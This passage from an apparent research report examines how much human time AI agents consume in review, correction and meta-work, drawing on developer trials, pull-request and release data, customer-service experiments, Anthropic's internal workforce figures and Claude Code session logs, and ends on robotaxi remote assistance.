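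People may also describe a failure as minor even when it created a lot of work for them. One participant threw away all of an agent's changes, made the fix by hand, wrote stricter instructions and began checking every diff before accepting it. They rated the failure only slightly serious and were still willing to delegate. A survey that measured the seriousness of failures but not recovery time would miss nearly all of that labor.

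Participants most often proposed changing the instructions as a long-term remedy (36% of proposed remedies). Others proposed restricting what the agent could do or checking more of its work themselves. People who had experienced a failure favored changing instructions and checking work, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to propose new restrictions.

### Accounts from companies that run agents

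Companies can describe how agents affect staffing, which individual users cannot. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. AI had led to few layoffs at these companies, but they were hiring less, and the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing people's roles. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, adds that the companies were all in the United States and ranged from law firms and hedge funds to trucking companies. Some had cut back on contractors, especially those overseas.

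Hiring can slow whether agents need light or heavy supervision. A company may need fewer recruits because its agents run almost unattended, or because its existing staff now supervise them on top of their old jobs. Replacing contractors with agents can also hide labor, because employees already on the payroll then check the agents' work.

Cawley (2026) reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* that some companies deliberately moved employees toward tasks that AI cannot yet do. This resembles the economists' model in which people handle the exceptions. Cawley also reports that workers can feel watched when leaders push AI, which may make them less willing to tell their managers how much time they spend correcting it. In Glean's survey, a third of workers said they exaggerated their AI skills, and another third said they played down how much AI helped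 them.

The interviews were anonymous, which should have made it easier to be frank. But Anthropic chose the companies from its own customers, and for variety rather than to represent the whole economy. Companies that had tried agents and given up were unlikely to be included. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025) has a similar weakness. It surveyed more than 500 technical leaders and found that organizations were moving from simple tasks to complex work across several teams. Leaders know what their companies have deployed but may not know how long their staff spend fixing the results.

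Named executives tend to speak at friendly events. VentureBeat reports that Sridhar Masam, chief technology officer of the New York Stock Exchange, said at an Anthropic event that the exchange was "rewiring our engineering process" around Claude Code, and that its engineers were building agents that could turn a written request into finished code. He was describing how much of the task the agents can do. To estimate how much supervision they need, we would also have to know how long engineers spend writing the requests and reviewing the code.

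Most unfavorable accounts come from individual users. One Reddit user in the study by Mittal and colleagues watched most of an agent's actions because it so often strayed from the request, and found that this took several times longer than doing the work by hand. A developer surveyed by Wu and colleagues wrote, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions." By contrast, an engineer at JetBrains was glad to be able to "try things that I was scared to try."

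These accounts may all be accurate, but someone who has spent months building a system of agents has a reason to present it as a success, and someone who has just lost a day's work has a reason to post about it. The developers whose Reddit discussions Park and colleagues studied also put a lot of effort into making supervision manageable, for example by planning more carefully and turning repeated corrections into standing instructions. If they report only the time they spend on current tasks, they leave out that effort.

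Anthropic estimates that its employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. That would be almost nine hours of a 40-hour week. The estimate comes from summaries of employees' chats with Claude, so it does not depend on their memory, but few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic, which makes them.

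## What productivity studies find once review and repair are counted

When people estimate their supervision hours, they leave out time they forgot or never thought to count. Measurements of finished work still reflect those hours, because time spent checking and repairing reduces how much people finish. For example, a developer who used to finish 10 changes a week might now have an agent that drafts 30, but finish only 12 because of the checking and repair. Output would appear to triple if drafts were counted, but finished changes would have risen by only 20%.

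The gap between drafts and finished work is only partial evidence of how much supervision agents need. Some drafts may not be worth finishing, and others may be delayed for reasons unrelated to the agent. A company can also finish more work by checking less of it, so a good study also has to measure changes in review and quality.

### METR's trials with experienced developers

The best-known measurement is METR's randomized trial of 16 developers on 246 tasks, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The developers worked on large public software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed tasks they wanted to do anyway and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI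 was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that it would cut the time by almost 40%.

These times include both writing the code and repairing it after a colleague's review, but not the time the colleague spent reviewing it.

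The researchers also labeled developers' activities in 84 hours of usable screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, 4% waiting for it, and additional time writing prompts. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

Checking explains only part of the slowdown. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it. If the recordings are typical, about 15 of those minutes went to reviewing and waiting. The other 104 went to the rest of the work, including prompting, so these developers would have saved no time even if the AI had responded instantly and its output had needed no review.

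Becker and colleagues think several features of the setting contributed to the result: the developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large, and much of the relevant knowledge was not written down. An expert in that position has a lot to explain to an AI and can often do the work quickly by hand. The trial was too small to show how much each feature mattered.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and AI now cut their time by an estimated 18%. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%. Both confidence intervals include no effect.

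METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and the true savings were probably larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyzed the data under assumptions chosen to favor AI and estimated a speedup of about 20%.

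Some developers also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. A trial that times each task separately can't easily measure the productivity of people who supervise several agents at once.

METR then tried a method that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. It collected 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output by hand, and METR divided that estimate by the time the staff member spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times.

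The method gives no credit for failed work or for setting up agents, but it counts the time people spent typing instructions for both, so in that respect it comes close to measuring human minutes per accepted result. But the transcripts, like other software logs, miss much of the time people spend reading, because METR counted a person as working only in ten-minute periods when they typed a message. The model also tended to count work as successful if the user left without complaining.

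METR regards the figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because people use agents for tasks they would otherwise skip. One staff member reviewed eight pieces of work and judged that the equivalent of 3.5 would not have happened without AI. The person with the largest time savings ran an average of 2.3 main agents at once, far fewer than long neglect times would allow, and the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5.

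The 19% slowdown was measured with tools that are now long out of date, and no equally clean number has replaced it. Developers were probably working faster with AI by early 2026, but nobody has measured by how much, and these studies all predate the models released that autumn. The gap between how much people think AI helps them and its measured effect is a more lasting result. Developers in the first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own time by about 40 percentage points. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, they typically said AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgments, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

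### Twice as many pull requests

A company can track thousands of changes over several years, which a trial can't. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before merging it into the project.

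The company reached the target in ten months:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Lines changed in a typical pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers with coworkers in the same month and attributed a gain of about 46% to AI at April 2026 levels of use. Developers also worked slightly more days, but this explains at most a fifth of the gain.

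The number of pull requests across the company roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The typical reviewer commented on about three a month throughout the study, but approved about twice as many as before without writing anything. The share of pull requests with no human reviewer rose from 11% to about 32%, and their number grew about ninefold.

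Human review also got slower. Pull requests labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. Among those that a person commented on, the slowest tenth used to take more than about 63 hours from start to finish. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times fell, but mainly because more of the work bypassed human reviewers.

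None of this produced an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. Developers often opened a pull request to fix a bug soon after merging AI-written code, but they were just as likely to open one for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their data don't cover outages, undiscovered defects or code that is hard to maintain.

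Quality may have stayed stable because many of the old reviews prevented little damage, because AI reviewers caught the same mistakes, or because the harm takes longer to appear. Reviews also teach developers about each other's code, and a team could lose that benefit without undoing any changes. The company spent less human review time on each pull request largely by checking less, so its experience doesn't show that agents' work has become quicker for a person to check.

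Its monthly spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold.

Elsewhere, human review has declined less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects at 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted each contributor equally, suggesting that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among the most heavily automated contributors, the human review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

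AI reviewers also add some checking work. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they checked whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid.

### From code to published software

Merging code is not the last step in producing software, and He and colleagues had no data on what the company released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub further along. They compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, for autocomplete and for agents that work alongside the developer:

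| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases (published versions) | 10% | 20% |

Agents that work on their own added another 34% to commits. The paper's headline result, which combines all three kinds of tool, is a 180% rise in coding activity and a 30% rise in releases. But the figure for releases leaves out agents that work on their own, which can't publish releases. Without those agents, commits rose by about 140%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 30% rise in releases.

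The findings are consistent with those of He and colleagues. Claude Code users on GitHub opened 146% more pull requests, so a doubling at one enthusiastic company is not surprising. Most of the disappointment comes from the other outputs, especially releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human effort. When an AI does the work of a stage, its output is useful only if a person reviews it:

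useful AI output = the smaller of (AI output) and (φ × human review effort)

Here φ is the amount of output that one unit of effort can review. If an agent produces 40 changes and a developer can review five an hour for four hours, only the 20 reviewed changes are useful. Better agents raise φ, and under full automation φ has no limit.

The researchers then estimated how much of a gain passes from one stage to the next. If output at one stage is multiplied by *A*, output at the next is multiplied by:

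(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponents reflect an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort at later stages. Doubling the lines of code raises output at the next stage by 43%, but raises releases, five stages later, by only 8%. Even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

This limit is probably too strict. The calculation assumes that human effort at every later stage stays fixed, but developers who save time writing code can spend some of it on review. The researchers also fitted the formula to autocomplete, which helps only with writing. Interactive agents raised files, commits and pull requests by much more than the formula predicts, probably because they also help with later stages. Most importantly, the elasticity measures how quickly the gains shrink but doesn't identify the cause.

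### Why releases rise less than code

Most of the gains disappear before a colleague sees the code, so queues for review can't be the main cause. With interactive agents, lines of code increased by 741%, but the gain had shrunk to 65% by the time developers opened pull requests. Colleagues' reviews could explain only the further drop to 20%. With autocomplete, pull requests and releases rose by almost the same amount, so review could explain little of the loss.

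A review queue also mostly delays work. If each review takes an extra day but reviewers keep pace with new submissions, releases come out a day later and the number of releases soon recovers. Output stays lower only if the backlog keeps growing or people abandon the work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that developers eventually merged fell only from 91% to 85%.

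The user's own checking is harder to rule out as a cause of the early drop from lines to commits. The drop could occur because developers read, test and discard most of what an agent writes before committing the rest, or because an agent writes 300 lines where a person would write 100. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations using GitHub's records.

There is better evidence that some of the extra work has little value. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026. But new apps received no more ratings in total during their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps might be worse, or users might just not have time to discover more apps. METR's staff also used agents for work they would otherwise have skipped.

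He and colleagues looked for padding in developers' output at their company and found none. Pull requests got larger, and after developers adopted AI, new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. These changes make it unlikely that developers met the target by splitting up their work, but they can't show whether customers wanted the features.

Counting releases may hide some of the gain. A team that publishes an update on the first of every month can put twice as many improvements into each one without releasing more often. Teams may also be held up by things other than the work of supervising agents, such as decisions about what to build, legal approval or customers who don't want weekly updates.

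These explanations would leave different traces:

| Explanation | Data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Colleagues can't review fast enough | The backlog keeps growing, and teams randomly given more reviewers publish more |
| Developers spend the saved time checking agents | Recordings show more time spent testing and discarding agents' code |
| The extra work has little value | Few people use the added features |
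| Release counts hide the gain | Each release contains more improvements that people use |

Until someone collects such data, we shouldn't treat the gap between 140% and 30% as a measure of how much work supervision takes. It shows only that counting code greatly overstates how much more software people get.

### Customer service and escalations to people

Customer service has a clearer final result than software, since a company can record whether a customer comes back with the same problem. An early study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured an AI that suggested replies to support workers. Workers resolved 15% more issues per hour, so each issue took about 13% less of their time. A person still took part in every conversation, which limited how much time the AI could save.

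An agent that answers customers itself can save more. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, in which human workers could take over the agent's chats. Chats that the agent finished alone were 64.6% shorter, but these were probably the easier chats, so the figure doesn't apply to every customer. Customers also rated these chats lower, which the study attributes to the agent's communication style rather than to a failure to solve the problem.

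The results differed when people had to step in. When a worker took over a request that was beyond the agent's abilities, customers were about as satisfied, and about as likely to return with the problem, as when a person handled the whole chat. But these chats took longer than fully human ones. In other cases, workers stepped in on their own initiative, before software for detecting customer frustration issued an alert. They could usually solve the problem but only partly improve the customer's mood.

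Whether an AI agent saves labor depends on how often it needs a person and for how long. Suppose a customer service chat used to take a worker ten minutes. An agent now handles 70% of chats alone, and the rest take a worker 13 minutes each because the customer has already had one failed conversation. Average human time falls to 3.9 minutes per chat. The company would save no labor if the agent handed more than 77% of chats to a worker.

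Stepping in early also requires someone to watch the chats. If workers spend an average of two minutes watching each chat, the human time in this example rises from 3.9 to 5.9 minutes, even though the chats do not get longer.

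## How supervision changes as agents take on more work

A company whose agents need less help with each task can still spend more time supervising them, if it gives them enough additional tasks. The total breaks down like this:

supervision hours = (agent-hours × interventions per agent-hour × time per intervention) + briefing and checking + meta-work

Suppose a team's agents work 100 hours a week and need a person four times an hour, for three minutes each time. A year later the agents are better and need a person only once an hour, but the team runs them for 600 hours a week.

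| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours per week | 100 | 600 |
| Interventions per agent-hour | 4 | 1 |
| Interventions per week | 400 | 600 |
| Hours spent on interventions | 20 | 30 |

Agent-hours rise sixfold and interventions per hour fall by three-quarters, so the total number of interventions still rises by half, from 400 to 600 (6 × ¼ = 1.5). The total would stay at 400 if agents needed a person only once every 90 minutes.

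Checking can grow faster than interventions. If the team spends three minutes checking each hour of agents' work, before and after, checking rises from 5 hours a week to 30. Total human time, including interventions, rises from 25 hours a week to 60, although human time per agent-hour falls from 15 minutes to six. The remaining interventions may also be harder and take longer, and a faster agent may need them more often.

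### Six agent-hours for every employee hour

Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce has the most detailed figures on a company in this position. Wilmers and colleagues think Anthropic could be a leading indicator for other employers because it has reorganized its work around AI. They combined employment records, software logs, calendars, surveys and interviewers' notes on job candidates, and talked to 17 employees.

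In March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its people for the first time, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). That comparison counted all agents, including those that no employee directed. By August, employee-directed agents alone were working six hours for every employee hour, and 19 in the research organizations. Agent hours per employee hour therefore rose about sixfold or more in five months.

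박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains how the researchers calculated the ratio. For employee hours, they multiplied headcount by 40 hours a week. For agent-hours, they added up the time agents spent in interactive sessions, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. They also counted the hours of any subagents, which are helpers that an agent launches to handle parts of its task.

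The six-to-one ratio would be four to one if employees actually worked 60 hours a week. Counting subagents affects the ratio's meaning more. An agent with five subagents logs six hours of work in one hour, though the person in charge may deal only with the main agent. Agents can also work at night. Six to one comes to 240 agent-hours a week for each employee, which fewer than two agents could produce by running all 168 hours of the week. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that each employee supervises six agents at once. When METR studied its own staff in January, even the person with the largest time savings ran only 2.3 main agents at once on average.

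The ratio does limit supervision. An employee who spent the whole week supervising agents could give each agent-hour at most ten minutes of attention, or about three minutes in the research organizations. Agents at Anthropic must therefore do most of their work unattended. This doesn't show that they need less attention per hour than they used to, since nobody knows how much of the available time people spent supervising them in March or in August.

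### Idle agents and unread output

Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. They base this partly on two figures that don't measure labor, the share of session time that agents spend waiting (80%) and the hours it would take to read everything agents write.

A waiting agent costs almost nothing, unlike an idle employee. The share of time it spends waiting can also rise without any change in what people do. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes and then waits ten minutes for its user to respond, so it waits half the time. If a new model does the same work in two and a half minutes and the user responds no faster, the agent waits 80% of the time.

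An overworked supervisor could produce the same figure as an absent one. If five agents each work for five minutes and then need five minutes of attention, their supervisor never gets a break, yet each agent is still held up 80% of the time.

Hochstein, who writes about software failures and complex systems, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Keeping them busy matters only if their work would have been worth more than what the person was doing instead. An engineer who leaves six agents idle for an hour to prevent an outage has probably made a good choice.

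The reading times vary enormously between departments:

| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The researchers counted the tokens that agents produced in interactive sessions and treated each one as 0.75 words. At the assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, 424 hours of reading per person per week is about 6.4 million words. Much of an agent's output is normally code and commands, which nobody would read word for word.

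Reading everything is also unnecessary, just as a manager doesn't need to read every email their staff send. An engineer who read one word in 50 would need about eight and a half hours a week. The work of supervision depends on how much of the output someone has to read to find the mistakes, which the calculation doesn't estimate. The assumed reading speed may also be too fast for the parts that deserve attention, since careful code review is slower than ordinary reading.

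Hochstein also criticizes the agents themselves, drawing on cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of 1980s safety research and holds that automation changes people's work instead of simply reducing it. In a well-known paper from that field, Klein and colleagues argued that a machine is a good team player only if it can work out what its human colleagues are doing and intend to do. Anthropic's agents interrupt engineers without knowing how busy the engineers are or signaling which problems are serious, which makes each intervention take longer. An agent could become much better at programming without getting better at coordinating with people.

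### More work on the agents themselves

Employees have responded by automating part of their supervision, but the automation also takes work. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive sessions in the fall of 2025 to 22% in the spring of 2026. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, attributes most of the growth to managing agents, for example by writing specifications for multi-agent runs, having agents review each other's work and monitoring their progress. Dominguez reports that the number of written standing instructions grew from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. That is more than two for each of Anthropic's just over 3,500 employees, and someone has to keep the instructions up to date.

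An automatic classifier produced the meta-work figures by using one-line summaries to sort 2,000 chats into those about agents and those about the actual work. The rise is too large to be sampling error. Even if only 1,000 of the summaries came from each period, each figure would have a margin of error of less than three percentage points. Misclassification is a more serious problem, because a single line may not show whether an employee wanted a plan for themselves or for another agent.

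The 22% is also a share of sessions, not of working time, so it doesn't support the suggestion in some news coverage that employees spend 22% of their time managing agents. The figure leaves out most ordinary supervision. When a developer has an agent fix a bug and then checks the fix, the session counts as actual work rather than meta-work. So total supervision could take up much more than 22% of employees' time, or less if the meta-work sessions are short.

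When meta-work makes up a growing share of sessions, the number of meta-work sessions can grow even faster. If the number of sessions tripled while meta-work's share rose from 10% to 22%, there would be 6.6 times as many meta-work sessions. But this work can save more time than it takes. A standing instruction that prevents one three-minute correction a day saves an hour a month, and colleagues can use it too.

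Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company is larger. Among technical staff who don't manage anyone, the increase is 16%. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now spend more of their time on strategy, which takes more discussion. Meeting time is close to supervision labor when it's spent deciding what to tell the agents, but not when it's spent deciding what to build.

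### What the extra supervision produced

Anthropic got much more output per person over the same months, at least by the measures it tracks. These are the increases that Dominguez reports since December 2025:

| Output | Multiple of December 2025 level |
|---|---|
| Commits per engineer | 5.1 |
| Queries per data scientist | 3.1 |
| Contracts per legal employee | 3.1 |
| Deals per salesperson | 1.7 |
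| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 |

Dominguez trusts the commits figure least, with good reason, since commits on GitHub rose several times as much as releases. An agent may also divide its work into smaller commits than a person would. The other measures could reflect Anthropic's rapid revenue growth during this period, since a salesperson with a popular product closes more deals with or without an agent.

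Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who hadn't, to separate the effect of agents from the company's growth. An engineer counted as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. The researchers compared each engineer's output before and after adoption, and subtracted changes that affected everyone in the same month. Output rose sharply after adoption.

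This is better evidence than the company-wide totals, but engineers chose when to adopt, and Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the timing was not random. An engineer about to start a large project has a good reason to try an agent that month, and would have written more code anyway. The comparison also measures only output, so it can't show whether adopters spent more or less time supervising agents than they used to spend writing code.

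To check the quality of agents' code, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* compares code that an agent wrote for someone with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same folder of a project. The researchers looked for signs of trouble, including deletion within 90 days, deletion as part of a bug fix, explicit reversals, suppressed warnings and notes about unfinished work. People deleted and reversed agents' code about as often as their own.

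The result applies to agents and their supervisors together, because people could correct the agents' code before committing it. It would look the same whether engineers spent two minutes or two hours checking each change. Engineers may also have kept the difficult changes for themselves, even within one directory. People delete only the bad code they notice, which is a particular concern at a company where nobody could read most of what agents write.

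Outsiders can't check any of this, because Anthropic published totals and charts without the underlying data. The company also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That doesn't necessarily mean supervision is light, because a person can let an agent lead a project and still spend hours reviewing it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually close access to the company. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, and METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

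### Fewer junior engineers

As agents took on more work, juniors' share of Anthropic's new technical employees fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. Their share of all technical employees fell from 21% to 14%. Outside the technical departments, juniors still make up about a quarter of new employees.

Anthropic tripled in size in a year, so a smaller share of juniors doesn't necessarily mean fewer juniors. If its technical staff had also tripled while the share of juniors fell from 21% to 14%, it would have twice as many juniors as before.

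There is some direct evidence that AI was a cause. In an April survey, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI. In their notes, interviewers also focus more on candidates' judgment and ability to work independently, and relatively less on technical expertise. This emphasis fits a job that is largely about deciding what agents should do and whether they have done it.

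Hochstein infers that managers think agents can replace juniors at well-defined tasks but cannot match the judgment of senior engineers. If other companies reach the same conclusion, this could lead to the shortage of experts that Catalini and colleagues predict, but the study can't show whether it will. The juniors Anthropic does hire may learn enough from working with agents to become experts, and for now the company can recruit experienced people from elsewhere.

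### Actions, questions and interruptions

The workforce study is mostly about totals. Anthropic has also published figures on individual Claude Code sessions, which show people stepping in less often.

The oldest figures come from Anthropic (2025), which analyzed 200,000 of its employees' sessions from February and August 2025. Between those months, the average number of human turns, meaning messages from a person, fell from 6.2 to 4.1 per session, even though task difficulty rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale. The longest run of actions without human input grew from about 10 to 21.

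*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic employees fell a further 39%, from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on the employees' hardest tasks doubled. The total number of interventions would still rise if the number of sessions grew by more than 64%.

Customers' sessions changed less. A turn is the time an agent works before it finishes, asks something or is stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly got longer in the months up to early 2026. Only the very longest turns changed much. The longest one in a thousand lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January, then got somewhat shorter. Anthropic's customer base was growing quickly, and new users tend to give agents less freedom, so experienced users'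 turns may have become longer even though the median was stable.

The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, some of the decline in supervision comes from users learning to leave an agent alone, as in the experiments with robot operators. But users were also choosing more ambitious tasks, which would lengthen turns even if they trusted the agent no more than before.

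Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic attributes this to beginners approving actions one at a time, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

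Approving actions in advance can save a lot of interventions. In a turn with ten actions, a user who approves each one responds ten times, while a user who approves all actions in advance and interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once every 11 turns. But the logs record only when people stepped in, not how long they spent watching. People who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

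Harder tasks bring back some of the questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. An agent that improves can therefore ask as many questions as before if its user gives it harder work. The reasons for stopping also suggest that capability alone won't remove them:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
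|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
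| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they were asking for | 5% |

Choices, vague requests, access and approval account for 71% of the agent's stops. In each case, the agent needs to know what the user wants or allows, and even a perfect programmer might have to ask. Companies can reduce such stops by giving clearer instructions or broader permissions, though broader permissions carry more risk. A better agent may also guess users' preferences more accurately. Slowness and getting stuck are more clearly problems that better agents can solve.

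Later data on who makes which decisions support this division. In the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analyzed from October 2025 to April 2026, each prompt led to about eight actions when users kept control of how to do the work, and about 16 when they let the agent make most of the decisions about what to do. Some of the increase in autonomy therefore depends on which decisions people hand over.

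Expertise has a similar effect. A novice's prompt typically led to five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. At 250 words a minute, the expert would need about 13 minutes to read the output, and the novice less than two and a half. Fewer messages per task can mean more to check after each one, so a drop in human turns doesn't show that people are spending less time.

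Over those seven months, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code also fell from 33% to 19%, while people used it more for data analysis, writing and running software. Anthropic estimates from freelance job prices that the average session's work became 27% more valuable. The prices are rough, but if people keep giving agents more valuable work, a constant number of turns per session can still mean less supervision per dollar of output.

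### Whether the increase is a cost or a choice

In the example at the start of this section, supervision rose from 25 hours a week to 60. With the better agents, the team could have done its original 100 agent-hours of work with ten hours of interventions and checking. The increase of 35 hours is the 50 hours spent supervising 500 additional agent-hours, minus the 15 hours saved on the original work. The team spent those 50 hours to get more done, so they are not evidence that agents have become harder to supervise. They were worth spending if the additional work is worth more than the wages and computing it took.

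Anthropic's employees seem to have used better agents partly to do more work. In August 2025 they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. This extra work included dashboards, documentation, extra tests and experiments that would have taken too long by hand. For almost every type of task, they reported spending somewhat less time and producing considerably more. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, employees still move on to harder problems as soon as a new model arrives. Other companies may be doing the same, since those Anthropic interviewed had hired fewer people but laid off few.

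Some of the increase is involuntary. One employee described an "eternal pressure" at Anthropic to move fast and use Claude for everything, and a company whose competitors double their output may feel forced to keep up. Colleagues who review the extra work may have had no say in whether it was worth doing. People also spend time fixing agents' mistakes, even when they delegate nothing new. In the 2025 survey, some employees spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude, and said they had to clean up its code or struggled to understand code they hadn't written.

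A company could tell the two apart by giving this year's agents a sample of last year's tasks, keeping the same standard for accepting the results, and counting all the human minutes. If the minutes fell, any rise in total supervision would come from additional or harder work. The 2025 figures are the closest available evidence, because human turns fell while tasks became harder. Interventions per task therefore likely fell, at least at Anthropic. But the figures are counts of messages, not minutes, and a message that follows 21 actions may take much longer to write than one that follows ten.

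A company can delegate more work to agents only while its employees have time to supervise it. At six agent-hours per employee hour, employees have at most ten minutes to supervise each agent-hour. If Anthropic doubled the ratio again, they would have at most five. Without hiring, the company would eventually have to make supervision quicker, automate more of it or accept more unchecked work.

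## Robotaxis and other services whose human helpers were counted

Office workers supervise agents between their other tasks, so it is hard to say how many people a company's agents need. Robotaxi companies employ people specifically to help their cars, and they know how many cars they run. Dividing the number of cars by the number of helpers gives a rough fan-out for machines in everyday commercial use, though the result depends heavily on which helpers are included.

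### What a remote assistant does

A robotaxi drives itself, but sometimes, when its software can't confidently interpret a situation such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to an operations center. A remote assistant there looks through the car's cameras and answers a question, approves the car's plan or suggests a path. The software decides whether to follow the advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, likens the people who assist Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers.

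Driving a car remotely is a different job from advising it. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates over a wireless connection, can handle only one car at a time, and can cause a crash if the video arrives late. An assistant who only gives advice can help one car for a few seconds and then move on to another. A short delay also matters less, because the car is still driving itself.

In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026, Waymo wrote that nobody drives its cars remotely. It has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but said it had never used it outside training. Tesla told the senator that its operators may drive a car as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour.

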